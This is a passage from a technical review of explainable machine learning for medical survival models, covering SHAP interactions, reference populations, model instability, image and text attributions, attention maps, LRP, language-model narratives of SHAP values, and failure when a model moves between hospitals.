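The last column of the table gives the pure interaction, which measures how far the effect of one factor on survival depends on the other. At one year, smoking lowers survival by 0.086 in a patient without diabetes and by 0.148 in a patient with it. At ten years, it lowers survival by 0.233 without diabetes and by 0.117 with it, because survival with diabetes is already low by then. Half of the patients have each factor, so the pure interaction is a quarter of the difference between these two drops. It is negative at one year, crosses zero just before year five, and is positive at ten years. On the log-hazard scale it is always zero, since each factor adds ln 2 whether or not the other is present.

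The same thing happens in Cox models generally. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues prove that a Cox model with independent variables and no interaction terms still has interactions on the hazard and survival scales. For two variables i and j, the interaction on the hazard scale is

h₀(t) × C × [exp(βᵢxᵢ) − average of exp(βᵢXᵢ)] × [exp(βⱼxⱼ) − average of exp(βⱼXⱼ)],

where C is the product of the average factors of all the other variables. It is zero only if one of the brackets is zero. In the two-factor model, each factor multiplies the hazard by 2 in this patient and by 1.5 on average, so the interaction in the cumulative hazard at one year is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025.

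An interaction in an explanation of survival probabilities is therefore not evidence that two risk factors reinforce each other in the body, or that a Cox model would have missed something. The log-hazard scale is better for finding which interactions a model has learned. But patients and doctors need survival probabilities, and researchers have questioned whether hazard ratios are easy to interpret even when all the Cox assumptions hold, as Langbein and colleagues note in their 2024 review.

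### SurvFD and SurvSHAP-IQ

The proof is part of a framework called SurvFD (survival functional decomposition). SurvFD splits a prediction into the average, an individual effect for each variable, a pure interaction for each pair, and further terms for larger groups. It also separates effects that change over time from those that don't.

To estimate these terms, Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues developed SurvSHAP-IQ, which extends SHAP to interactions. For variables i and j, it computes

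v(M, i and j) − v(M and i) − v(M and j) + v(M)

at each time point and takes a weighted average over all sets M of the other variables. As before, v is the average prediction when only the listed variables are known. With two variables, M can only be empty, and the one-year interaction is 0.6703 − 0.7445 − 0.7445 + 0.8032, or −0.016. The individual effects are −0.0586 each. Ordinary SHAP adds half of the interaction to each of them, which gives the familiar −0.066. Analysts usually stop at pairs, and the method then spreads any larger interactions over the pairs and the individual effects.

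Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues tested the theory in ten simulations, each with 1,000 patients and three variables. The hazard formulas ranged from a plain Cox model to curved effects with interactions that changed over time. They decomposed the true hazard and survival functions for one patient, so any unexpected term had to come from the scale, not a badly fitted model. In the plain Cox simulation, interactions appeared on the hazard and survival scales, as predicted.

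Even the log-hazard decomposition did not always match the formula. One formula contained the term x₁x₃² multiplied by a function of time. Because x₃² averages 1 rather than 0, part of this term appeared as an individual effect of x₁ that changed over time, although the formula's separate term for x₁ did not change over time.

They then fitted a Cox model without interaction terms and a boosted model to each simulation. The boosted model had the higher C-index in eight of the ten simulations, and the Cox model did in the two simplest. The terms added up to the predictions almost exactly for both models, even where the Cox model could not represent the true interactions.

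The main cancer example from Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues is a boosted model that predicts survival with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. It uses nine numerical variables and has a C-index of 0.927 on the 150 patients it was trained on and 0.758 on 77 others. The gap suggests that it also learned some chance patterns. The variables with the largest attributions were age, the tumour's largest diameter and the mitotic rate, which measures how many tumour cells are dividing. A small diameter and a low mitotic rate each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. They suggest that the two variables are partly redundant in the model.

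However, a model with no interaction on the log-hazard scale can produce the same pattern. In the two-factor model, for a patient with neither risk factor, each factor has an individual effect of +0.059 on one-year survival, and their interaction is −0.016. The melanoma explanation covers only survival, so it can't show whether the boosted model learned an interaction between diameter and mitotic rate or whether the survival scale created it. Repeating the calculation on the log-hazard scale would help to settle this.

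They also explained a random survival forest for 144 breast cancer patients with 76 variables, mostly gene measurements. None of the 2,850 pairs of variables ranked among the 76 most important terms. They take this as support for using a Cox model without interaction terms on these data, although a forest trained on so few patients may have been unable to detect interactions.

### Correlated variables

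Marginal SHAP fills in the variables it treats as unknown with values from the whole reference population, regardless of the values of the known variables. Conditional SHAP uses only values from patients who resemble the patient in question on the known variables. The two methods give the same attributions if the variables are independent, but clinical variables rarely are.

Suppose a model predicts one-year survival from diabetes status alone, giving 0.905 for patients without diabetes and 0.819 for patients with it. Half of the patients have diabetes. The dataset also records high blood sugar, which 90% of the patients with diabetes and 10% of the others have. For a patient with both, the prediction is 0.043 below the average prediction of 0.862. The marginal attributions are −0.043 for diabetes and zero for high blood sugar, because changing the blood sugar never changes the prediction.

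The conditional calculation attributes part of the change in the prediction to blood sugar. Once we know that the patient has high blood sugar, diabetes is 90% likely, and the expected prediction falls from 0.862 to 0.827. If we already know about the diabetes, learning the blood sugar changes nothing. Blood sugar's attribution is the average of −0.034 and zero, or −0.017, which leaves −0.026 for diabetes. Both sets of attributions add up to −0.043.

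Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this in real data. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality in 25,535 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so body mass index had no marginal attribution, but it had a clear conditional one because it is correlated with variables the model used.

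In survival models, the credit a variable receives through its correlation with another can also change over time. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues simulated a hazard in which one variable had a growing effect, a second had a constant effect, and a third had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Marginal attributions gave the third variable no credit, while conditional attributions gave it a time-varying effect and interactions that were not in the hazard formula.

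Researchers disagree about whether to prefer marginal or conditional attributions. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional attributions, warns that marginal ones can mislead when variables are strongly dependent, because they rely on predictions for implausible patients. A marginal method might, for example, combine a 15 mm breast tumour with stage T3, which by definition means a tumour larger than 50 mm. The training data contain no such patient, so a forest or neural network's prediction for one is arbitrary. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, favours marginal attributions, arguing that the conditional approach is causally unsound.

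Chen and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose, and their experiments support this. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked variables to average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, which can include variables that the model ignores and whose values therefore don't affect its output. In a second experiment, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one because it gave some credit to genes the lasso had dropped.

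An analyst who wants to find out what a model computed should therefore use marginal attributions and check whether they depend on combinations of values that no real patient could have. Conditional attributions are suited to finding variables that carry information about the outcome. They can also show that a model depends indirectly on a variable its developers left out, such as ethnicity. But they require estimating how all the variables are related, which is difficult and adds error.

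### The reference population

An attribution also depends on which patients the analyst compares with. For marginal attributions in a Cox model, on the log-hazard scale, this follows from a short formula that Chen and colleagues give for linear models:

φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ),

where μⱼ is the variable's mean in the reference population. Suppose the coefficient for donor age is 0.02 per year and a transplant team receives an offer of a kidney from a 55-year-old. Compared with donors whose average age is 40, the age adds 0.30 to the log-hazard. Compared with donors whose average age is 60, it subtracts 0.10. A patient likely to receive offers mostly from older donors would find the second comparison more useful, but the predicted graft survival is the same in both.

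The two-factor model shows the same dependence on the survival scale. The patient has diabetes and smokes, and the predicted one-year survival is always 0.670.

| Reference population | Its average predicted survival | Diabetes | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have diabetes, half smoke | 0.803 | −0.066 | −0.066 |
| All have diabetes, half smoke | 0.745 | 0 | −0.074 |
| Nobody has either | 0.905 | −0.117 | −0.117 |
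| One artificial patient with average values | 0.819 | −0.074 | −0.074 |

In a diabetes clinic (second row), every patient has diabetes, so it gets zero attribution even if the model uses it. The last row uses a common shortcut that replaces each unknown variable with its mean. This saves computing time, but the prediction for a patient with mean values generally differs from the mean prediction across patients, so the attributions add up to a different total.

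Correlations between variables in the reference population can affect an attribution as much as the variables' averages do. In one simulation by Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, the correlation between the variables rose from 0 to 0.9 while the hazard formula and the patient stayed the same. One variable's marginal attribution to the log-hazard, averaged over time, went from −0.62 to +1.78. It changed because the formula contained the product of two variables, and the average of that product depends on their correlation.

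### Disagreement between methods and between models

SHAP and LIME often disagree because a SHAP attribution and a LIME coefficient measure different things. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that LIME's coefficients, unlike SHAP's attributions, don't add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, so a reader can't check whether anything is missing.

Small changes in data preparation also affect SHAP and LIME differently. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of 120 cases before and after grouping numerical values into bins, as when a hospital records age in bands. With three bins of equal width, the typical change in SHAP was about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder variables in the middle of the ranking. Some explanations changed substantially even though the prediction barely changed.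 With five or more bins, LIME explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. The three highest-ranked variables stayed the same throughout, so the top of a list is more reliable than the order further down.

A more serious problem arises before anyone runs an explanation method, because researchers can often train many models that have nearly the same accuracy but may use the variables differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines how randomness in training produces such models, and compares attributions between pairs of models that predict the same class for the same case.

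Suppose a kidney dataset contains two almost perfectly correlated measures of the donor's kidney function. One model gives all the weight to the first measure, and another gives it all to the second. Their predictions are nearly identical, but their marginal attributions are completely different, and each explanation is correct for its own model.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of variables by importance can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining the model can reverse the importance of two correlated variables. A faithful ranking reflects the model, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one puts all the variables in order. When retraining reverses the two variables, a faithful ranking has to change as well, so a stable ranking must either contradict one of the two models or declare a tie, which makes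 it incomplete.

Boosting makes the problem worse. If the first tree happens to split on one of two correlated variables, later trees are fitted to the remaining errors, which leaves less for the other variable to explain. In the basic theory of Caraker and colleagues, the favoured variable gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, it gets 5.3 times as much, even though the two variables are equally informative. Random forests grow their trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees increases.

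Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. To address this, they propose training many models and averaging the attributions. The number of models needed is about 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the true difference in importance between two variables and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If σ is three times Δ, this comes to 25 models. In their tests, averaging over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, and equally important variables were reported as ties.

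Averaged attributions describe the whole group of models, though, and can be wrong for a single model if a hospital uses only that one. They do match the predictions if the hospital averages those too, because the SHAP values for an average of several models are the averages of their SHAP values.

### Impossibility results and replies

Even with one fixed model, many readers want to know how the prediction would change if the patient's value changed, which an attribution doesn't measure. Suppose a model uses only body mass index and predicts high risk for very thin and very heavy patients. If a thin patient's predicted risk equals the average of 30%, the SHAP attribution is zero, even though a slightly higher index would lower the prediction.

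*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that such cases are not rare. The theorems apply to methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and which treat a variable separately if it acts separately in the model. They also assume that the model can take many shapes, as neural networks can, and that some reference patients lie outside the range of values in question. Under these assumptions, any attribution can occur with any model behaviour near the patient. In the worst case, a user who knows only the attribution can't do better than random guessing at telling whether the prediction rises or falls with the variable.

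In a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for overall survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the Shapley values alone.

Training on real data may not produce the worst possible model, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to guess whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. They checked these guesses by changing each variable by up to 10% of its range and rerunning the model. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some tabular datasets but not on images. None of the datasets involved survival,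 and the networks for tabular data were small, so the results don't show how often SHAP is misleading for a typical transplant model.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, argue that the problem lies in what people ask of an explanation, not in the algorithms. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model might behave on other patients that the prediction alone does not rule out. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are also informative if the model's output is known to change slowly and smoothly.

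These results are compatible with those of Bilodeau and colleagues, who accept that attributions recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. In a Cox model without interactions, a reader can calculate the coefficient from a log-hazard attribution and the patient's distance from the reference mean. It is harder to recover the behaviour of a boosted model. The uveal melanoma model adds up 100 trees, each with a depth of only four, but their sum is not a shallow tree, so the theorem for shallow trees doesn't cover it. Günther and colleagues recommend giving users extra information, such as how stable the model's output is when the patient's values change slightly.

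Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To see how a prediction depends on donor age, an analyst can enter a series of ages and plot the results as an individual conditional expectation curve. This takes few runs for one variable. For ten variables changing together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, provided the output can't change too steeply.

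### What has to accompany an attribution

A reader can interpret an attribution only if it comes with the output it explains, that output's scale and time point, the reference population and its average prediction, and whether the calculation was marginal or conditional. For the patient with diabetes who smokes, this statement would be enough: "The model predicts a one-year survival of 67.0%, compared with an average prediction of 80.3% in a population where half have diabetes and half smoke. Diabetes and smoking each contribute −6.6 percentage points, including half of their −1.6-point interaction, in marginal SHAP values on the survival scale."

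The attributions for this invented model can be calculated exactly. For a real model, the analyst should also report the number of samples, the variation between repeated runs, and the range of attributions across retrained models of similar accuracy. If variables are strongly correlated, the analyst should either warn that the split between them may be arbitrary or give a single attribution for the group.

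If the reader wants to know how the prediction depends on smoking, the analyst should also report the recalculated prediction. For the same patient without smoking, the model predicts 81.9% survival, a difference of 14.8 percentage points, which is more than twice the SHAP attribution.

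## Explaining predictions made from images and text

An attribution to donor age is useful because doctors know what donor age means. Images and notes reach a model as pixels and words, which often mean little on their own. A dark purple pixel on a pathology slide could belong to a cancer cell, a healthy cell or a fold in the tissue. Analysts therefore usually group pixels and words into larger units before explaining a prediction. They also have to decide what replaces a unit they remove, and the explanation depends on both the grouping and the replacement.

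### From pixels and words to patches and phrases

An image has too many pixels to treat each one as a separate variable. Langbein, Koenen and Wright explained a brain cancer model that uses images of 226 by 226 pixels. An exact SHAP calculation on those 51,076 pixels would have to consider 2^51,076 sets of pixels. Sampling from these sets doesn't fully solve the problem, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. Hiding one pixel barely changes the prediction, even if the cell it belongs to matters a lot.

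LIME therefore usually works with superpixels, connected areas of similar colour. The software hides random selections of superpixels instead of altering a patient's values, and the simple model has one coefficient for each superpixel. SHAP can use the same units. A large superpixel may mix tumour and normal tissue, while very small ones have the same problem as single pixels. For whole slides, the obvious units are the patches that the survival model already uses, although their square borders cut through glands and clusters of cells.

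Text raises a different problem, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. The invented clinic note used earlier includes the sentence "CT shows no liver metastases." Suppose a model predicts a one-year survival of 40% from the whole note. Deleting the word "no" makes the note report liver metastases, and the prediction falls by 15 points to 25%. That drop measures the effect of reversing the scan result. Deleting the whole sentence measures the effect of not having the result, and the prediction falls by only 3 points to 37%.

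Treating sentences as units also makes the calculation manageable. The note's 21 words form about 2.1 million sets, while its four sentences form only 16. Phrases are better units when one sentence contains several findings.

Gradients can also produce word-level attributions. A language model represents each word, or fragment of a word, as a vector. The software calculates an attribution for every number in the vector and adds these attributions to get one value per word. This avoids deleting words, but "no" and "metastases" still get separate values that can only be interpreted together.

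### What takes the place of a removed patch

The invented three-patch slide from the section on image models shows how much the replacement matters. Its patches contain tumour cells (attention weight 0.67), immune cells (0.24) and normal tissue (0.09), and its risk score is 0.68. The table gives the results of removing the tumour patch in different ways and recalculating the attention weights.

| What replaces the tumour patch | New risk score | Change |
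|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.24 | −0.93 |
| A vector of zeros | −0.19 | −0.87 |
| A copy of the normal tissue | −0.18 | −0.86 |
| A copy of the immune cells | −0.29 | −0.97 |
| An identical patch from elsewhere in the tumour | 0.68 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is correct, but it measures only how this patch differs from the rest of the tumour. If aggressive tumour fills the slide, every patch could have an attribution near zero, even though the tumour determines the prediction. Replacing the patch with tissue from other patients would instead measure how this tumour differs from theirs.

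The training images probably contained no grey or black squares, so covering part of an image with one may change the model's output because the image looks strange, not because information is missing. Deleting a sentence from a patient's note can have a similar effect if the model has learned that healthier patients tend to have shorter notes. An analyst can instead replace the sentence with the corresponding one from another patient's note, but the new sentence may contradict the rest of the note.

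### Gradients over time

A gradient map shows how much the predicted survival at a chosen time would change if each pixel changed slightly. It measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so a region can strongly affect the prediction and still have a gradient near zero if making it slightly darker or lighter no longer makes a difference. Gradient maps are also noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the image with random noise added.

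Other methods turn gradients into contributions. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which implicitly compares the image with one where every value is zero. In ordinary colour coding, an all-zero image is black, whereas empty glass on a slide is white. Langbein, Koenen and Wright point out that zero is a risky baseline in tabular data too, because a laboratory value of zero can indicate a disease. Integrated gradients works like GradSHAP(t), but instead of many reference patients it uses a single comparison image that the analyst chooses.

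For a survival model, the software can draw a separate map for each time point. Differences between these maps are easy to misread. In a Cox-type network, the gradient of predicted survival with respect to pixel j is

∂S(t|x)/∂xⱼ = −H(t|x) × S(t|x) × ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ.

Only the last factor differs between pixels, and it does not depend on time. The map therefore has the same pattern at every time point, and only its overall strength changes. The product H × S is 0.09 when predicted survival is 90%, reaches its maximum of 0.37 when survival is 37%, and falls to 0.15 when survival is 5%, so a map that fades in later years doesn't show that the tissue has become less important. DeepHit has no such constraint, so its maps can change pattern over time.

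Langbein, Koenen and Wright applied GradSHAP(t) to a DeepHit-type model for glioma, a brain cancer. The model used slide images, age, sex and two genetic markers, and had a C-index of 0.713 on 266 test samples. They explained its prediction for a 43-year-old man whose tumour had a favourable mutation in an IDH gene but lacked 1p/19q codeletion, another favourable change. His predicted survival was above average in the first months and below average later. The IDH mutation raised the prediction throughout, though less at later times, while the image lowered it throughout. A map of the image's contributions highlighted mainly cells that lowered the prediction. The map can't show whether the model responded to the cells' size, number or stain colour.

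### What attention maps leave out

An attention map colours each patch of a slide by its attention weight. The model already computes these weights to make its prediction, so the map needs no extra computation, but it doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the predicted risk. In the three-patch slide, the immune cells have the second-highest weight, and removing them raises the risk score from 0.68 to 1.02. Their presence therefore lowers the predicted risk, but on the map they look like a weaker version of the tumour patch.

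Patches that look dim on an attention map can also affect the prediction. Suppose one patch has a weight of 5% and 950 others have 0.1% each. The map shows one bright spot, but the other patches contribute 95% of the weight in the pooled vector. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) adds that the nonlinear steps in these networks can give a low-attention patch a substantial effect on the prediction.

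The colour scale can mislead as well. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* rescales the scores on each slide to run from 0 to 1, so the highest-scoring patch has the same colour on every slide, whether its original score was 0.2 or 0.002. Pathologists confirmed that the highlighted areas were broadly consistent with tumour, and the paper treats the maps as qualitative evidence only. This caution is justified because a model that makes a wrong prediction from a tumour would highlight it too.

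Even an accurate map shows only where the evidence is, not which tissue feature the model used. *SCALE* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the relevant features may extend across the whole slide, in which case a location explains very little. If a map highlights the edge of a tumour, the model may have detected immune cells, dead tissue or a darker stain. To find out which, an analyst has to change one of these features, keep the rest of the image the same and rerun the model. *SCALE* works towards such counterfactual explanations for whole slides. Another option is to build the model from concepts that a pathologist can name, so that its output is expressed directly in those terms.

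### Testing whether a map is misleading

One test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and draws the map again. The randomised network contains nothing learned from patients, so if the two maps look alike, the original mostly reflects the image itself, such as its dark nuclei and sharp edges. A map that changes passes this test but may still highlight the wrong regions. Analysts should compare the maps before rescaling them, because rescaling can stretch tiny random differences in attention across the whole colour range and make them look like a finding.

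A deletion test removes regions of the image, from brightest to dimmest on the map, and records the model's output after each step. If the map is right, the output should change quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds regions in the same order. For a classifier, the usual summary is the area under its confidence curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

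*Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) ran the deletion and insertion tests on maps made with Grad-CAM, which locates important regions from the gradients in a network's later layers. An older type of model had a deletion score of 0.68 and an insertion score of 0.41, so its output depended weakly on the highlighted regions. Newer models based on attention or transformers did better. But the test used only ten patches, and the models classified tissue rather than predicting survival.

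The deletion test has to be modified for survival scores, because some regions raise the predicted risk and others lower it. In the three-patch slide, removing the tumour patch lowers the score from 0.68 to −0.24, and then removing the immune cells raises it to 0.05. A single area under the curve of score against regions removed would mix the two effects. Analysts should separately delete the regions that raise risk and those that lower it, and compare each result with that of deleting random regions of the same size.

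*GCE-MIL* (2026) sets three requirements for the evidence behind a slide prediction. The selected patches alone should support the prediction (sufficiency), the prediction should depend on them (necessity), and it should be possible to extract a definite set of patches from the model's continuous scores (recoverability). The paper reports that existing attention-based methods fail all three. Because it also proposes a replacement, an independent comparison would be stronger evidence, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an attention map is faithful.

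### A breast cancer model with slides and clinical data

Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues explained a model that combines images and tabular data. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), where 990 of 1,097 breast cancer patients had both slide patches and complete clinical data. The average patient had 523 patches. A pathology encoder turned each patch into 1,536 numbers, and attention pooling combined the patches. A DeepHit output layer then predicted survival from the pooled patches and eight clinical variables. These were age, type of surgery, menopausal status, number of lymph nodes examined, overall stage, and separate stages for the tumour, lymph nodes and metastases. The combined model had a C-index of 0.74 on 148 test patients, but this doesn't measure how much the slides add.

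The explanation covered the six patches with the highest attention and the eight clinical variables. These 14 units form 16,384 subsets, few enough to calculate SHAP values exactly, including interactions between pairs. The calculation replaced removed patches with other patches from the same patient, and removed clinical values with values from the whole dataset.

In the results for one patient at 4.24 years, the selected patches had large attributions. Among the clinical variables, there was a strong favourable interaction between having no cancer in the lymph nodes and having had a lumpectomy, which removes only part of the breast. Surgeons tend to perform lumpectomies for early tumours, so this interaction is not evidence that the operation itself improves survival.

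All the interactions were between patches or between clinical variables, with none across the two types of data. The network could have learned such links, because it multiplies the image numbers by the clinical numbers before making a prediction. But replacing a patch with another from the same tumour may have hidden them, since the swap may barely change the image information and so leave little for a clinical variable to interact with. Patches can still interact with each other because their attention weights must add up to 1, so replacing one changes the weights of the others.

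An analyst could test for links between the two types of data by replacing the whole slide with slides from other patients, and repeating this for many patients. The large attributions of the six patches don't validate the attention map, because the explanation included no low-attention patches for comparison.

Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues also explained the predicted probability of death in the time interval. The effects had the opposite sign, as expected, but some of the interactions between patches differed. The pattern of interactions in an image therefore depends on the output scale, as it does for tabular data.

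### Relevance propagation and the pan-cancer study

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a neural network's output and passes it back, layer by layer, to the inputs. Each neuron's share goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ] × Rₖ.

Here aⱼ is the output of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k, and R is the relevance. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 received 3 from one input and −1 from another, the rule assigns those inputs relevances of 3 and −1. When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares can become very large, so practical versions modify the rule. On an image, bright regions received a large share of the output. LRP divides the score, whereas SHAP divides the difference between the score and an average prediction, so the two can disagree about the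 same image.

*Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* (Keyl, Keyl and colleagues, 2025) applied LRP to a DeepSurv-type network trained on 15,726 patients with 38 types of solid cancer. All had received systemic treatment, such as chemotherapy, at the University Hospital in Essen, Germany. The 350 variables included blood tests, earlier diagnoses, treatments and tumour mutations. A separate network measured muscle, bone and fat on CT scans from 5,395 patients, and the model received these measurements rather than the images. An attribution to muscle volume is clear without a heat map, but the model can't use anything on the scan that wasn't measured.

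The C-index for overall survival was 0.762 in cross-validation. It averaged 0.75 across cancer types, compared with 0.69 for a Cox model fitted to all the cancers. The Cox model used only ten variables, so the gap doesn't show how much the network would improve on a regression that used the same information.

LRP attributed 90% of the relevance to 114 of the 350 variables. The most relevant were C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), the thyroid hormone fT3, a score of how well the patient copes with daily activities, the presence of metastases, and the enzyme LDH. Keyl and colleagues suggest that fT3 may deserve more attention in the clinic.

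They also found significant interactions in 1,373 of 8,294 pairs of variables. For example, high C-reactive protein raised the predicted risk more when the platelet count was low. The network outputs a log-hazard score, so converting hazards to survival probabilities did not create these interactions. In one patient, a raised C-reactive protein did not count as unfavourable, possibly because of a high platelet count, but a doctor would still need to look for an infection.

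For an external check, Keyl and colleagues applied their approach to 3,288 Americans with advanced lung cancer, using 18 variables. In each dataset, they fitted a line relating each variable's values to its attributions. The slopes from the two datasets had a correlation of 0.9, while the correlation for interactions was 0.59. This shows that the main patterns recur in another country, but not how accurately the German model would predict survival there. The slopes also agreed closely with hazard ratios from Cox models of one variable at a time. That makes a gross error in LRP unlikely, but confounding can affect those hazard ratios too.

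Some of the attributions illustrate confounding. Heart failure, gastritis and duodenitis (inflammation of the upper gut) counted in the patient's favour. Keyl and colleagues suggest that doctors may record conditions such as gastritis mainly when a patient has no acute, life-threatening problem. Even if the network learned this association correctly and LRP reported it correctly, gastritis does not prolong life. They give a similar warning about treatments, because doctors did not assign them at random.

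They also describe how the importance of each variable changes as the disease progresses. However, they ordered patients who had died by survival time, so the resulting curves compare different patients and do not follow anyone over time.

### Language models that turn SHAP values into a narrative

Lists of attributions are hard to read, so some researchers ask a language model to describe them in prose. *Narrative-based Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Making* (Pan, 2025) does this for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Pan trained a random survival forest and calculated SurvSHAP(t) attributions at each patient's predicted median survival time. Pan then gave a language model the patient's values, the attributions above 0.01 and a short medical description of each variable.

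Pan rated narratives from five language models, which ran locally to protect patient data. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, produced narratives consistent with the SHAP values. Another model's narratives were well written and gave sensible medical reasons but confused positive and negative attributions. A reader without the original numbers would probably miss this error. Today's stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes. No clinicians or other outside readers assessed the narratives.

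In an example from the best model, the signs are right, but the narrative leaves out the average prediction, without which the attributions have no meaning. The forest predicted a median survival of 1,661 days, and the narrative listed six unfavourable factors whose attributions add up to −0.27. The patient's predicted survival at the median is 50% by definition, so the average prediction for that day must have been about 77%, if the omitted variables contributed little.

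The largest attribution, −0.16, belonged to a calcium level of 4.89 mmol/L. The interpretation in the narrative was that this level was a sign of bone loss and tumour activity. It is nearly twice the upper limit of normal and could also be a recording error, but a fluent medical explanation makes it less likely that anyone will check for one. The narrative also included speculation about why the prediction was longer than the patient's actual survival of 1,359 days, but SHAP values can't explain that difference.

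The prompt was part of the problem. It called for "potential interactions that fit the narrative", but ordinary SHAP values don't identify interactions, so the language model could only guess at them. It also called for a convincing account, in terms of what the forest had learned, of any attribution that conflicted with medical knowledge. Such an account could hide a fault in the model. For example, the forest counted older age as favourable in some patients, which Pan regards as a likely fault.

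The narrative adds wording and general medical knowledge to the SHAP values, but no further evidence about the forest. To get new evidence, an analyst could rerun the forest with a normal calcium level and report how much the predicted survival curve changes.

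## Why a model can fail in another hospital, and whether explanations reveal it

SHAP explains a prediction using the model, the patient's input values and a reference population. The calculation doesn't use patient outcomes, so if a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere and its predictions are wrong there, the explanations can look the same as before.

Models often do worse on new patients for two reasons, overfitting and distribution shift. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training data that don't recur in other patients, even at the same hospital. Distribution shift is a difference in patients, measurements or outcomes between the hospital that supplied the training data and the hospital using the model. More training data from the original hospital reduces overfitting but not distribution shift.

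### Overfitting in a kidney graft model

*Phase-specific kidney graft failure prediction with machine learning model* (Salybekov, Wolfien and colleagues, 2025) used American registry records to predict graft failure in five periods after transplantation. For the first three months, its boosted-tree model had an AUC of 0.97 on training patients and 0.73 on held-out patients. Both groups came from the same registry, so the drop reflects overfitting, not a change of hospital. The dataset for this period had only 298 patients, and the researchers held out about 30 of them for testing.

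Measuring the effect of moving a model to another hospital requires comparing its AUC there with its AUC on held-out patients from the original hospital. If the AUC were 0.73 on the held-out patients and 0.65 at the new hospital, only that drop of 0.08 could come from the move. Without the held-out figure, the effect of the move is hard to separate from overfitting. Borakati and colleagues describe a model of harmful drinking after liver transplantation whose AUC was 0.93 in training and 0.69 in an external cohort. They attribute the drop to extreme overfitting, which is plausible with 116 patients, but some of it could also come from differences between the cohorts.

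The important variables in the kidney model included creatinine, body mass index, donor and recipient age, and a standard index of donor quality. All are sensible predictors of graft failure, but a model can overfit even with sensible predictors, so the list of variables doesn't show whether this one did. For example, a model might give grafts from donors aged 41 to 43 a higher risk than grafts from donors aged 44 because a few in the younger group happened to fail in the training data.

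### Two hospitals with different baseline hazards

Suppose a reference patient has a constant hazard of death of 0.05 per year at hospital A and 0.10 at hospital B, perhaps because B's patients are frailer in ways that neither hospital records. Diabetes doubles the hazard at both hospitals. Hospital A's model is correct there, and hospital B starts using it unchanged.

| Patient | Five-year survival predicted by A's model | True five-year survival at A | True five-year survival at B |
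|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patient | 78% | 78% | 61% |
| Patient with diabetes | 61% | 61% | 37% |

The model still ranks B's patients correctly, because it predicts a higher risk for those with diabetes, and their risk is in fact higher. The C-index therefore does not show that the model underestimates the risk of death, which for a reference patient is predicted to be 22% but is actually 39%.

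The attributions don't change either. If the analyst uses A's patients as the reference population and half of them have diabetes, the average predicted survival is 69.3%. The prediction for a patient with diabetes is 60.7%, so diabetes gets an attribution of −8.6 percentage points, whichever hospital the patient attends. That attribution correctly describes the model's prediction, but at B the prediction is 24 points too high. A model with the right baseline for B would give diabetes −11.9 points. On the log-hazard scale, the attribution is 0.35 with either baseline.

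Switching to B's patients as the reference population doesn't expose the error. If half of them have diabetes, the attribution stays the same. If 80% have it, the attribution shrinks to −3.4 points, but it would shrink just as much if the predictions were right.

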